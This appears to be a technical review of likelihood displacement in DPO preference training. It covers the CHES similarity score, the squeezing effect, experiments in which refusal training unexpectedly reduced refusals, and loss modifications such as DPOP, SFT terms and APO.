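Computing the score for a dataset takes one pass of the model over the data, without any training.

To justify the simplification, Razin and colleagues measured the coefficients in three models on two datasets and found that, on average, over 69% were positive. They acknowledge that the negative share is not negligible and rely on experiments to show that the score still works.

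The simplification also discards the sizes of the coefficients. If the model is almost certain of a token, the push and the coefficients at that position are close to zero, but CHES gives the position the same weight as one where the model is very unsure. CHES also ignores the benefit of contrasting two different tokens in the same context. At the first difference between the responses, it adds and subtracts the same embedding, which gives zero.

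As a result, the score can miss differences that determine the outcome for near-copies. The previous section's 100-token example assumed identical embeddings at corresponding positions, so its CHES score is zero in every version, whether the chosen response gained or lost probability. CHES is also zero for every pair of single tokens, because the model predicts both from the same hidden embedding. So it can't explain why the chosen token's probability falls more in some of these pairs than in others.

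### Why the score depends on length

Suppose that every hidden embedding is the same vector of length 1. This is an extreme case, but it isolates the effect of length. If the chosen response has 2 tokens, $H^+$ has length 2 and the scores are as follows:

| Tokens in the rejected response | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 − 4 = +2 | 0 |

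In this case, a chosen response of $n^+$ tokens and a rejected response of $n^-$ tokens have a CHES score of $n^+(n^--n^+)$. The score is positive when the rejected response is longer and negative when it is shorter, even though the model represents all the text identically.

In real models, the embeddings of different responses tend to point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset, Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the inner products between these embeddings were positive. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on how models collapse during preference training, cites earlier work for a likely reason: the hidden states of pretrained models share a common mean. If this mean is $\mu$, the CHES score contains the term $n^+(n^--n^+)\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, which grows with the difference in length regardless of what the two responses are about.

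Razin and colleagues' example pairs show this pattern. In one of Gemma-2B's ten highest-scoring pairs, both responses explain how to make a fishtail braid, the chosen one in 268 tokens and the rejected one in 564. In one of Llama-3-8B's ten lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the rejected response has only 16 tokens and no recipe.

For filtering data, they define a length-normalized version, which replaces the sums by averages:

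$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}=\Big\langle\frac{H^+}{n^+},\frac{H^-}{n^-}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\frac{H^+}{n^+}\Big\rVert^2$$

If the two average embeddings have the same norm, the length-normalized score is highest, at zero, when they are identical. A pair of near-copies therefore ranks near the top, which is consistent with the Hamming argument. Under the unnormalized score, it can rank below a pair of clearly different texts. For example, if the average embeddings have norm 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 400 score 300 × (0.9 × 400 − 300) = 18,000. A pair of near-copies with equal token counts scores about zero.

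A longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient, which makes the chosen response's probability more likely to fall. This is a reason to include length in a score meant to predict such falls, but not in one meant to measure similarity. The unnormalized CHES score combines length and similarity.

### The percentile experiment

Razin and colleagues tested whether CHES identifies the pairs that cause displacement in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They used two datasets of general instructions, with 5,000 randomly selected pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 human-judged pairs from AlpacaFarm. They removed pairs with empty responses or with empty or very long prompts, and cut the remaining texts to 512 tokens.

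For each model and dataset, they ranked the pairs by unnormalized CHES score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. The two outermost subsets contained the 512 pairs with the lowest scores and the 512 with the highest. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each subset with one pass of DPO at $\beta=0.1$, which is only 16 updates at 32 pairs per batch. They measured how much the average log-probability of each subset's chosen responses had changed, and averaged the results over three runs.

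They repeated the procedure with two other similarity measures, normalized edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. The inner product is a simpler alternative to the CHES score that also uses the model's internal representations.

On UltraFeedback, in all three models, the higher a subset's CHES scores, the worse the change in the log-probability of its chosen responses. Chosen responses became much less likely in the subsets with the highest scores and more likely in those with the lowest. The other two measures did not predict the falls. When Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by either of these, chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset, including those with the most similar pairs, and the few falls were small. They report similar findings for AlpacaFarm, for IPO in place of DPO, and for learning rates five times higher and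 half as high.

These results show that CHES is a good predictor for short training runs on ordinary preference data, but not that it works because it measures similarity. The score depends strongly on length, and the experiment included no ranking by length alone. If subsets ranked by $n^+(n^--n^+)$ had shown the same order, the hidden embeddings would have added little. Low-scoring pairs also tend to have long chosen responses, whose log-probability can rise by more because it is a sum over more tokens. Filtering by the length-normalized score reduced the harm in the refusal experiment in the next section, which is some separate evidence that similarity matters.

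Both measures that failed are symmetric, meaning they give the same value if the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. CHES and the gradient condition are not symmetric. In the example with identical embeddings, CHES is +2 for a chosen response of 2 tokens and a rejected response of 3, but 3 × (2 − 3) = −3 after a swap. A symmetric measure can show that two responses strongly affect each other, but not which gradient is longer. This limitation could explain part of CHES's advantage, and it would also apply to a symmetric measure that was better than edit distance.

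### What the result means for the Hamming argument

The percentile experiment is strong evidence against using edit distance to find harmful pairs in a typical dataset. It is much weaker evidence on whether training on a pair of near-copies can make the chosen response less likely. Razin and colleagues similarly accept that Pal and colleagues showed displacement from small edit distances in controlled settings, but conclude that edit distance is not indicative of displacement in more general ones.

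A percentile only compares pairs within one dataset, so the closest 512 pairs, about a tenth of the UltraFeedback selection, aren't necessarily near-copies. UltraFeedback contains answers that models wrote separately, and two such answers of a few hundred tokens will usually differ at most positions. In the 100-token example, the chosen response lost probability only if 6% or fewer of the tokens differed. Ordinary data may contain few pairs that close, apart from short, formulaic answers.

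The pairs that CHES ranks highest are not near-copies either. In one of the ten highest-ranked pairs for Llama-3-8B, the prompt asks what a man will charge for two birdhouses. Both responses restate the problem, but the chosen one then calculates the correct price of $32 in 210 tokens, while the rejected one sets up mistaken proportions over 425 tokens. The responses share a subject and some phrases, but few long passages. CHES and the Hamming argument may identify largely different sets of pairs.

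The average could rise even if the subset contained some near-copies whose chosen responses became less likely. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 pairs were near-copies and all of them fell within the closest 512. If each of their chosen responses lost 5 in log-probability and each of the other 462 gained 1, the subset's average would still rise by about 0.41.

The short training runs also make near-copies look less harmful. If the two gradients are almost the same, most of the update cancels and both responses change slowly, so 16 updates may be too few for a fall in the preferred response's likelihood to build up.

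A small distance between the two responses can make the preferred one less likely under the conditions in the previous section, but distance doesn't predict this in ordinary data. These claims are compatible because most of the variation in edit distance in ordinary data is among pairs that are far apart. Whether two answers differ in 70% or 90% of their tokens depends mostly on wording and length, and the derivation gives no reason to expect displacement to depend on that difference.

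The result transfers poorly to datasets that developers build by editing responses, such as the JSON pairs of Fodeh and colleagues, where nearly all the pairs are close. Edit distance barely varies among these pairs, so it might again fail to rank them, but the mechanism behind the Hamming argument could affect most of the dataset. A direct test would be to replace a controlled number of tokens at controlled positions in ordinary chosen responses, then train long enough for the margins to grow equally. The GPT-2 experiment with added words is a small version of this test that uses fixed phrases instead of natural responses.

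### Later tests and other measures of similarity

Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES improves general instruction following. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tried it on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a model's responses with those of a fixed competitor. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with and without a correction for the length of the responses:

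| Training | Win rate, corrected for length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO after CHES filtering, 90% of pairs kept | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO after CHES filtering, 50% of pairs kept | 6.16% | 11.93% |

Filtering made the model worse, and stricter filtering made it worse still. This doesn't contradict the percentile experiment, which measured the log-probability of chosen responses, not the quality of the model's output. Razin and colleagues had suggested that displacement is often benign in general instruction data and may not need a remedy there. But the result is evidence against routinely filtering by CHES.

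The size of the harm is uncertain. Filtering also shrinks the training set, and without a run on the same number of randomly selected pairs, we can't tell how much of the decline comes from losing those particular pairs. Pang and colleagues took their baseline models from an earlier public release, so the training settings may have differed. They were also promoting a competing method, which trains on pairs with nearly equal quality ratings by SFT instead of discarding them. They also object that computing CHES scores for 60,000 pairs took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, while training on the full dataset took about 40.

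Their data also show that responses of similar quality are not necessarily similar in content. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. When Pang and colleagues measured distance with a separate embedding model, the responses in pairs with a smaller rating gap tended to be further apart. They attribute this to the limits of the embedding model. Another explanation is that two good answers can take quite different approaches, and a bad answer can follow the same outline as a good one.

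Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also object that filtering removes pairs that still contain useful information. They instead select problematic pairs by a small difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses. This takes less computation than comparing hidden embeddings, but it doesn't measure how similar the responses' content is, since a 300-token story and a 300-token recipe could both have a log-probability of −208. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a measure of the quality of preference pairs, treats token-level edit distance and the difference in log-probability as two separate distances.

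CHES and these other measures score each pair separately, so they don't account for the interference between pairs that Kim and colleagues observed. The percentile experiment trained on groups of 512 pairs with similar scores, so its results combine each pair's own effect with the effects of the others. A preferred response that doesn't lose probability when its pair is trained in a low-scoring subset could still lose probability when a developer trains on the full dataset.

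## Which responses gain the lost probability

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other responses. This displacement is benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

Displacement is more likely to be benign when a prompt has many good answers, as a request for a poem does. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement on math problems is catastrophic because these problems have few correct solutions. They cite four studies from 2024 in which DPO tended to lower scores on math and reasoning benchmarks. But even on a math problem, probability can move from one correct derivation to another, so a fall in the chosen response's log-probability doesn't prove harm by itself.

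### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues began with single-token answers because long responses are hard to sort into good and bad. They took 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can accept or reject. With each prompt, they asked whether the model would make a particular statement about ends justifying means. They used one pass of SFT to train the models to answer statements that endorsed this view with words such as "No" and "Never", and other statements with words such as "Yes" and "Sure".

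In each DPO run, they trained on one prompt and one pair of tokens for 100 steps, with $\beta=0.1$. They tried ten randomly chosen prompts for each pair of tokens and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout. The table shows the average fall in the chosen token's probability and the most notable tokens that gained:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
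|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "Sure" |

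These are the largest falls between any two steps of a run, so the chosen token may have regained some probability by the end.

The biggest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03 for "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, is also one of the least worrying. The same word in lower case, or with a space in front, is a separate token, and the notable gains went to other spellings of "Yes", so a user would have read the same answer. The fall of "No" in OLMo-1B was catastrophic, because training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" much more likely. In all three models, the harmful gains appeared when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

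The experiment also shows that displacement doesn't require limited model capacity, one of the causes that Tajwar and colleagues proposed. A model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity to learn a one-token answer to one prompt, yet the chosen token lost most of its probability.

### Why an opposite answer can gain

In the position-by-position derivation, which held the hidden embedding fixed, the chosen token always gained probability at the first position where the responses differed. But training a complete model also changes the embedding. Razin and colleagues analyse the combined effect for a single pair of one-token responses, treating the hidden embedding $h$ as a free parameter.

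Let $d=W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$ be the difference between the two token unembeddings, and let $\bar W=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,W_z$ be the average unembedding, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The exact form of their Theorem 1 can be rearranged as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)=c\,\Big[\big\langle W_{y^+}-\bar W,\;d\big\rangle+\big(1-\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\lVert h\rVert^2\Big]$$

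where $c$ is positive. The term with $\lVert h\rVert^2$ comes from training the unembeddings. It is never negative, which is why the chosen token could not lose probability in the earlier derivation.

The other term comes from moving the hidden embedding $h$. DPO moves it in the direction $d$ because this raises the chosen token's score relative to the rejected token's. This movement changes the score of every token $z$ in proportion to $\langle W_z,d\rangle$. If the average score rises by more than the chosen token's score, the movement lowers the chosen token's probability.

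By Theorem 1, the chosen token loses more probability when its unembedding has a large inner product with the rejected token's, which is one measure of their similarity. It also loses more when other likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction $d$.

Theorem 2 identifies which tokens gain. For any token $z$ outside the pair,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=c\,\big[\langle W_z,d\rangle+\text{a term that is the same for every such token}\big]$$

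The token whose unembedding is best aligned with $d$ therefore gains the most log-probability, whether or not it was likely beforehand.

That token need not resemble the chosen one. The direction $d$ has one component along the chosen token's unembedding and another perpendicular to it. Razin and colleagues found that the perpendicular component was longer for every model and pair in the table above. Earlier research suggests that unembeddings encode meaning as directions. If so, subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" could remove much of the negation that the two words share, leaving a direction in which "Yes" scores higher. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it depends on the model's unembeddings.

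### An example with three words

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "No", "Never" and "Yes". Each word's logit is $wh$ plus a bias, where $h$ is a single number that starts at 0. The unembedding $w$ is 1 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The biases give the words starting probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. Training changes only $h$.

Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the direction 1 − 3 = −2. The logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" change at rates of −2, −6 and +2, in units of $c$. Their average, weighted by the starting probabilities, is −1.6. Subtracting this average gives log-probability rates of −0.4, −4.4 and +3.6. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, but both lose probability to "Yes".

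Now suppose the training pair prefers "No" over "Yes" instead. The table follows both cases until the margin has grown by 4:

| Training pair | Growth of the margin | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| "No" over "Never" | 2 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.58 |
| "No" over "Never" | 4 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| "No" over "Yes" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| "No" over "Yes" | 4 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.0008 |

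In both cases "No" ends up less likely than it started, although with "Yes" as the rejected word it first rises to about 0.82. The lost probability goes to the opposite answer when the two words in the pair have similar meanings. It goes to "Never" when they have opposite meanings, so the answer remains negative. The experiments with one-word answers showed a similar pattern.

The example starts with $h=0$ and keeps the unembeddings frozen. In a real model, training the unembeddings raises the chosen token's probability, so that probability falls only if the change in $h$ lowers it by more.

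This fall in probability does not require shared text after the first difference, so its mechanism is separate from the one behind the Hamming argument. Both can affect a longer response. Movement along $d$ affects the first token where the responses differ, and later shared tokens can lose probability through the Hamming mechanism. Training on a pair of short refusals that begin with "No" and "Never" could therefore make the preferred one less likely even if they share no other words.

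When there are several training pairs, the chosen tokens of other pairs can also gain probability, as "Maybe" did in the earlier example of interference. That example assumed that the prompts' hidden embeddings had a positive inner product, which Razin and colleagues found was true of all the prompts in their one-word experiment.

It is much harder to predict which longer responses gain probability. According to Theorem 7 of Razin and colleagues, the change in a response's log-probability depends on how its hidden embeddings align with those of the chosen and rejected responses, and each alignment can raise or lower the log-probability. Beginning like the chosen response also generally raises it, while beginning like the rejected one lowers it. Razin and colleagues leave open which kinds of responses gain most in general.

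### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose that the lost probability goes to whatever is already most likely under the model. They first consider only the downward push on the rejected response. When this push acts directly on the logits, it lowers the rejected token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

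If the rejected token is already unlikely, it has almost no probability to give up. The most likely token must then gain mainly at the expense of tokens that the update did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. As an illustration, take four tokens and a single downward push with a step size of 1:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
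| After pushing D down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After pushing A down | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

Token D loses only 0.008 of probability, but A gains 0.10, nearly all of it from B and C. Pushing down A, the most likely token, instead spreads its probability over the alternatives.

For simple linear models, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They also find that squeezing tends to be worse when the model's distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected token is less likely. Longer SFT usually makes the distribution more concentrated, which could explain why they saw chosen responses lose more probability after longer SFT.

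Their account also suggests that on-policy data should be safer. Responses from another model or a person often contain tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability, while its own samples tend to contain high-probability tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the idea to models that process images and text, and attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already identify as bad. DPO's weighting does little to limit their effect at first, because every pair starts with the same weight.

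### Tracking fourteen kinds of response

Ren and Sutherland looked for the lost probability by tracking responses that never appeared in training. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from one of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they measured the log-probabilities of fourteen types of response at regular intervals.

They arranged these responses by fit to the prompt and edit distance from the chosen response. The closest group contained the two training responses, the model's own initial answer and several rephrasings, some of which changed only the format and others only the meaning. A more distant group contained fluent but irrelevant text, such as the answer to another question. The most distant group contained text that was not language, such as the chosen response with its words in random order.

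None of the tracked responses became more likely during DPO. Rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability faster than the chosen response did, and rephrasings of the rejected response lost it faster still. In Kim and colleagues' single-update experiment, a response similar to the chosen one became more likely. The difference suggests that an early gain for similar responses can disappear with more training.

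When Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on different types of response, training on one text written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probability of others, even when their meanings were very different. They suggest that this happens because ChatGPT's texts share a distinctive style.

To find where the probability had gone, researchers added up the log-probabilities of the most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. If the responses had 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53.

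This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. However, the selected tokens don't form a response the model would write, because the model predicts each one based on the chosen response's preceding text, not the previously selected tokens. The measurement therefore doesn't show which complete responses gained probability or whether they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration could lead to repetitive text.

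They also tested the explanation by first running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the total for the top tokens also rose more slowly. Compared with the model prepared in the ordinary way, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons before DPO, 65% after two passes of DPO and 69% after four, with ChatGPT as the judge. With Claude as the judge, it won 47%, 52% and 60%. This is stronger evidence for the squeezing account than the tracking alone, although the extra SFT also changed the reference model and the starting point in other ways.

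### Where squeezing can and cannot explain the fall

Squeezing cannot be the cause in the one-word experiments. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the upward and downward pushes on the logits of all other tokens cancel. In the four-token example, a step with B preferred over D raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.41 and lowers A's from 0.70 to 0.52.

Razin and colleagues base this objection on their proof for models with a fixed hidden embedding. The OLMo-1B result is also evidence against squeezing. "No" was the most likely token at the start, with a probability of 0.85. Under squeezing, lowering the probability of "Never" should have made "No" even more likely, but its probability fell to 0.01.

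Once two longer responses have diverged, the pushes no longer cancel in this way. Squeezing after the rejected prefix can then also affect the chosen response if the two prefixes have similar hidden embeddings. This could reconcile the two accounts, and Ren and Sutherland note that the effect becomes more complicated with both pushes and many tokens.

Later work has extended the idea of squeezing without settling the disagreement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect as the same thing as likelihood displacement, the observed fall in probability. It traces the fall to negative updates that quickly enlarge the model's prediction errors in directions where the loss curves sharply. But squeezing is only one possible cause of displacement, and the one-word experiments show that there can be another.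 *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the analysis of squeezing to GRPO and defines a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

### Refusal training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train, so the data were on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal.

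A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal. If both responses were refusals or both were non-refusals, a separate reward model's scores determined which was better. Because the models already refused often, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Razin and colleagues trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts. After training, the model complied with some prompts for which it had originally produced two refusals. The chosen responses had become less likely, and harmful responses had gained probability. This training aimed only to increase refusals, so the trade-off developers usually make between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

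The reward model that broke the ties is unlikely to explain the models' move towards compliance, because Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random. If the reward model had given higher scores to softer or more engaging refusals, DPO could have moved the models towards compliance.

Refusal rates fell both in models trained on pairs of two refusals and in models trained on pairs of two non-refusals. The result for two refusals resembles that of training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", where both answers shared the meaning that training was supposed to reinforce. The drop for two non-refusals is less surprising, because those pairs give the model no example of a refusal to learn from.

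The refusal experiment is evidence against the view that on-policy data prevents displacement. Rejected responses sampled from the model are less likely to start out improbable, but DPO can make them improbable during training. Squeezing alone also does not clearly explain why compliance rose. The models initially refused most prompts, so their most likely responses were presumably refusals, and squeezing should have made those more likely. An explanation based on the similarity of the chosen and rejected responses fits this result better, although the theorems do not predict compliance specifically.

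### Three remedies for the lost refusals

Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent the drop. The first kept all the pairs but added an SFT term to the loss to make the chosen response more likely. This prevented the fall in refusal rates.

Another remedy was to replace the model's own samples with "gold" responses supplied with SORRY-Bench. These came from a varied set of models, some with safety training and some without, and human raters had labelled them. With this data, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rates did not fall. It is unclear why this worked, because the gold data differed from the original in both the source of the responses and the contrast between chosen and rejected ones.

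For the last remedy, they kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, meaning the pairs whose two responses the model represented least similarly. Refusal rates rose more than with the SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, displacement lowered refusal rates again.

Training on 5% of the data could also limit the damage from displacement because the models train less. But less training alone cannot explain why refusals increased, so the models must have learned something useful from the remaining pairs. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, so the filter favoured the examples with the clearest training signal about safety.

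A developer who already has refusal labels could select such pairs directly, without computing hidden embeddings, and would probably keep many of the same examples. CHES should be more useful when no label shows whether two responses differ in the way that matters. The filtering result differs from the general instruction tests by Pang and colleagues, where removing high-scoring pairs made the model worse. Most pairs in the refusal data contained two responses of the same type, so discarding them removed little information about when to refuse.

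### How far the results extend

The largest model in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The results show that catastrophic displacement can happen, but not how common it is in larger models or in training that mixes refusals with other tasks. Razin and colleagues do not claim it is universal, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully.

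The theorems apply to models of any size. Displacement depends on the geometry of the embeddings, which could make it more or less likely as models grow. The experiments don't show that size alone helps. Llama-3-8B had the largest fall in the one-word tests, and the refusal rate of its instruction-tuned version fell by 41 percentage points, compared with about 26 for Gemma-2B-IT. But the models come from different families and were trained differently, so these comparisons don't establish a trend.

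Later experiments have found displacement outside refusal training, but often in models of similar size. For example, Pipano and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries also used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues still described displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

Refusal training with DPO doesn't always reduce refusals. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) examines attacks that look harmless and exploit the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. DPO on 4,410 pairs improved refusals for most of the models tested, but by the strictest measure, even the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, failed to refuse two thirds of the attacks. The task and data differ from those behind the SORRY-Bench result, so this finding neither replicates nor contradicts it. If the training pairs contrasted refusals with compliant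 responses, the improvement would agree with what Razin and colleagues found after filtering.

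## Changes to the loss that protect the chosen response

In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to the loss stopped refusal rates from falling, with no change to the training data. Researchers have proposed many other changes to the DPO loss to protect the chosen response. Some add terms that keep its probability from falling, while others weight the two responses differently or change how the loss keeps the model close to its reference.

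A formula from Yuan and colleagues makes it easier to compare these proposals. Suppose a training step moves the parameters by $\eta\,(d^+g^+-d^-g^-)$, where the weights $d^+$ and $d^-$ depend on the loss. To first order,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx \eta\big(d^+\lVert g^+\rVert^2-d^-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx \eta\big(d^+\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-d^-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\big)$$

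In DPO the two weights are equal. A larger $d^+$ makes the chosen response more likely to gain probability, but it also raises the probability of the rejected response if the two gradients are aligned.

### Terms that hold up the chosen response

DPOP, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, it is

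$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\Big)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When the chosen response is at or above its reference probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's.

This separates the two outcomes that DPO scores equally. Both responses started at 0.10, and $\beta$ was 0.1. If the chosen response ends at 0.20 and the rejected one at 0.02, there is no penalty and the loss is 0.585. If they end at 0.05 and 0.005, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\lambda=1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ falls from 0.23 to −0.46, so the loss is 0.951, higher than the 0.693 before training.

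With a smaller penalty, the losses of the two outcomes are closer together. At $\lambda=0.1$, the second outcome has a loss of 0.616, which is still lower than the starting model's. In general, a fall of 1 in the chosen log-probability cancels the benefit of an increase of $\lambda/\beta$ in the margin.

The penalty therefore discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. In the earlier example with five possible responses, one trained model wrote E almost every time and gave the chosen response A a probability of only 0.001, down from 0.2. Its DPO loss was about 0.01 per pair. Under DPOP with $\lambda=1$, its loss is 1.10. But if the margin had grown by 100 instead of 46, the DPOP loss would be back to about 0.01, with A still at 0.001. The near-perfect solutions that Fisch and colleagues identified still exist under DPOP, but they require a larger margin.

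In the formula for a single step, the penalty makes $d^+/d^-$ equal to $1+\lambda/\beta$ while the chosen response is below its reference probability. With the values above, this ratio is 11. In the earlier table, a DPO step with chosen gradient $(1,0)$ and rejected gradient $(2,1)$ changed the two log-probabilities by −1 and −3. With the penalty active, they change by +9 and +17, so both responses become more likely but the margin shrinks.

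That would be a poor result if it continued, but the penalty switches off once the chosen response returns to its reference probability. If the gradients and step strength stayed the same and the penalty were active in one step out of ten, the chosen response would not change on average, and the rejected one would lose 1 per step.

An SFT term has no such switch. It adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ to the loss, so the chosen response gets an upward push however likely it already is. Added to DPO, it gives

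$$\frac{d^+}{d^-}=1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, this ratio is 1.2 at the start of training and about 16 once the margin has grown by 50. DPO's updates weaken as the margin grows but the SFT term's do not, so late in training the model mostly imitates the chosen responses.

The SFT term rules out solutions in which the chosen response has almost no probability, because $-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. The term is smallest when the model gives the chosen response a probability of 1. This may be harmless for a math problem with one short solution, but for a poem request it pushes the model to put all its probability on one poem, even though many others would be good answers.

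Yuan and colleagues compared several losses on TL;DR, measuring log-probabilities on held-out pairs. Three of the losses contain an SFT term: CPO, which has no reference model, and RRHF and SLiC-HF, which stop contrasting the two responses once the margin is large enough. The chosen log-probability rose consistently with these three and with DPOP, but tended to fall with DPO and a variant that corrects for length. The losses differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added term. However, the four losses contrast the two responses in very different ways, and the chosen log-probability rose with all of them.

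Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives each response its own term. One version, APO-zero, minimizes

$$-\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\Big)+\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)$$

At the start of training, the two pushes are equally strong, so the first step goes in the same direction as DPO's. Their strengths diverge later. With $\beta=0.1$, if the rejected response has lost 50 in log-probability and the chosen one has not changed, the upward push on the chosen response is about 38 times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. A second version, APO-down, is designed to make both responses less likely, the rejected one by more. It is meant for cases where the model can already write something better than the chosen response.

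### Different weights for the two responses

How much extra weight should the chosen response get? If the inner product of the gradients is positive, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls when

$$\frac{\langle g^+,g^-\rangle}{\lVert g^+\rVert^2}\;<\;\frac{d^+}{d^-}\;<\;\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert^2}{\langle g^+,g^-\rangle}$$

This rearranges the general gradient condition in Yuan and colleagues. A ratio below the range makes the chosen response less likely, and a ratio above it makes the rejected response more likely. For the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, the range is 2 to 2.5, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low and the DPOP penalty's ratio of 11 is far too high.

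Such a ratio exists unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. But the upper end of the range is only $1/\cos^2\varphi$ times the lower end, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. The upper end is 23% above the lower at a cosine of 0.9, and 2% above at 0.99. Near-copies have closely aligned gradients, so a fixed weight chosen in advance will probably fall outside the range.

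Yuan and colleagues propose computing the weight from the gradients themselves. Their normalized variant divides each gradient by its length, so the update follows

$$\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+\rVert}-\frac{g^-}{\lVert g^-\rVert}$$

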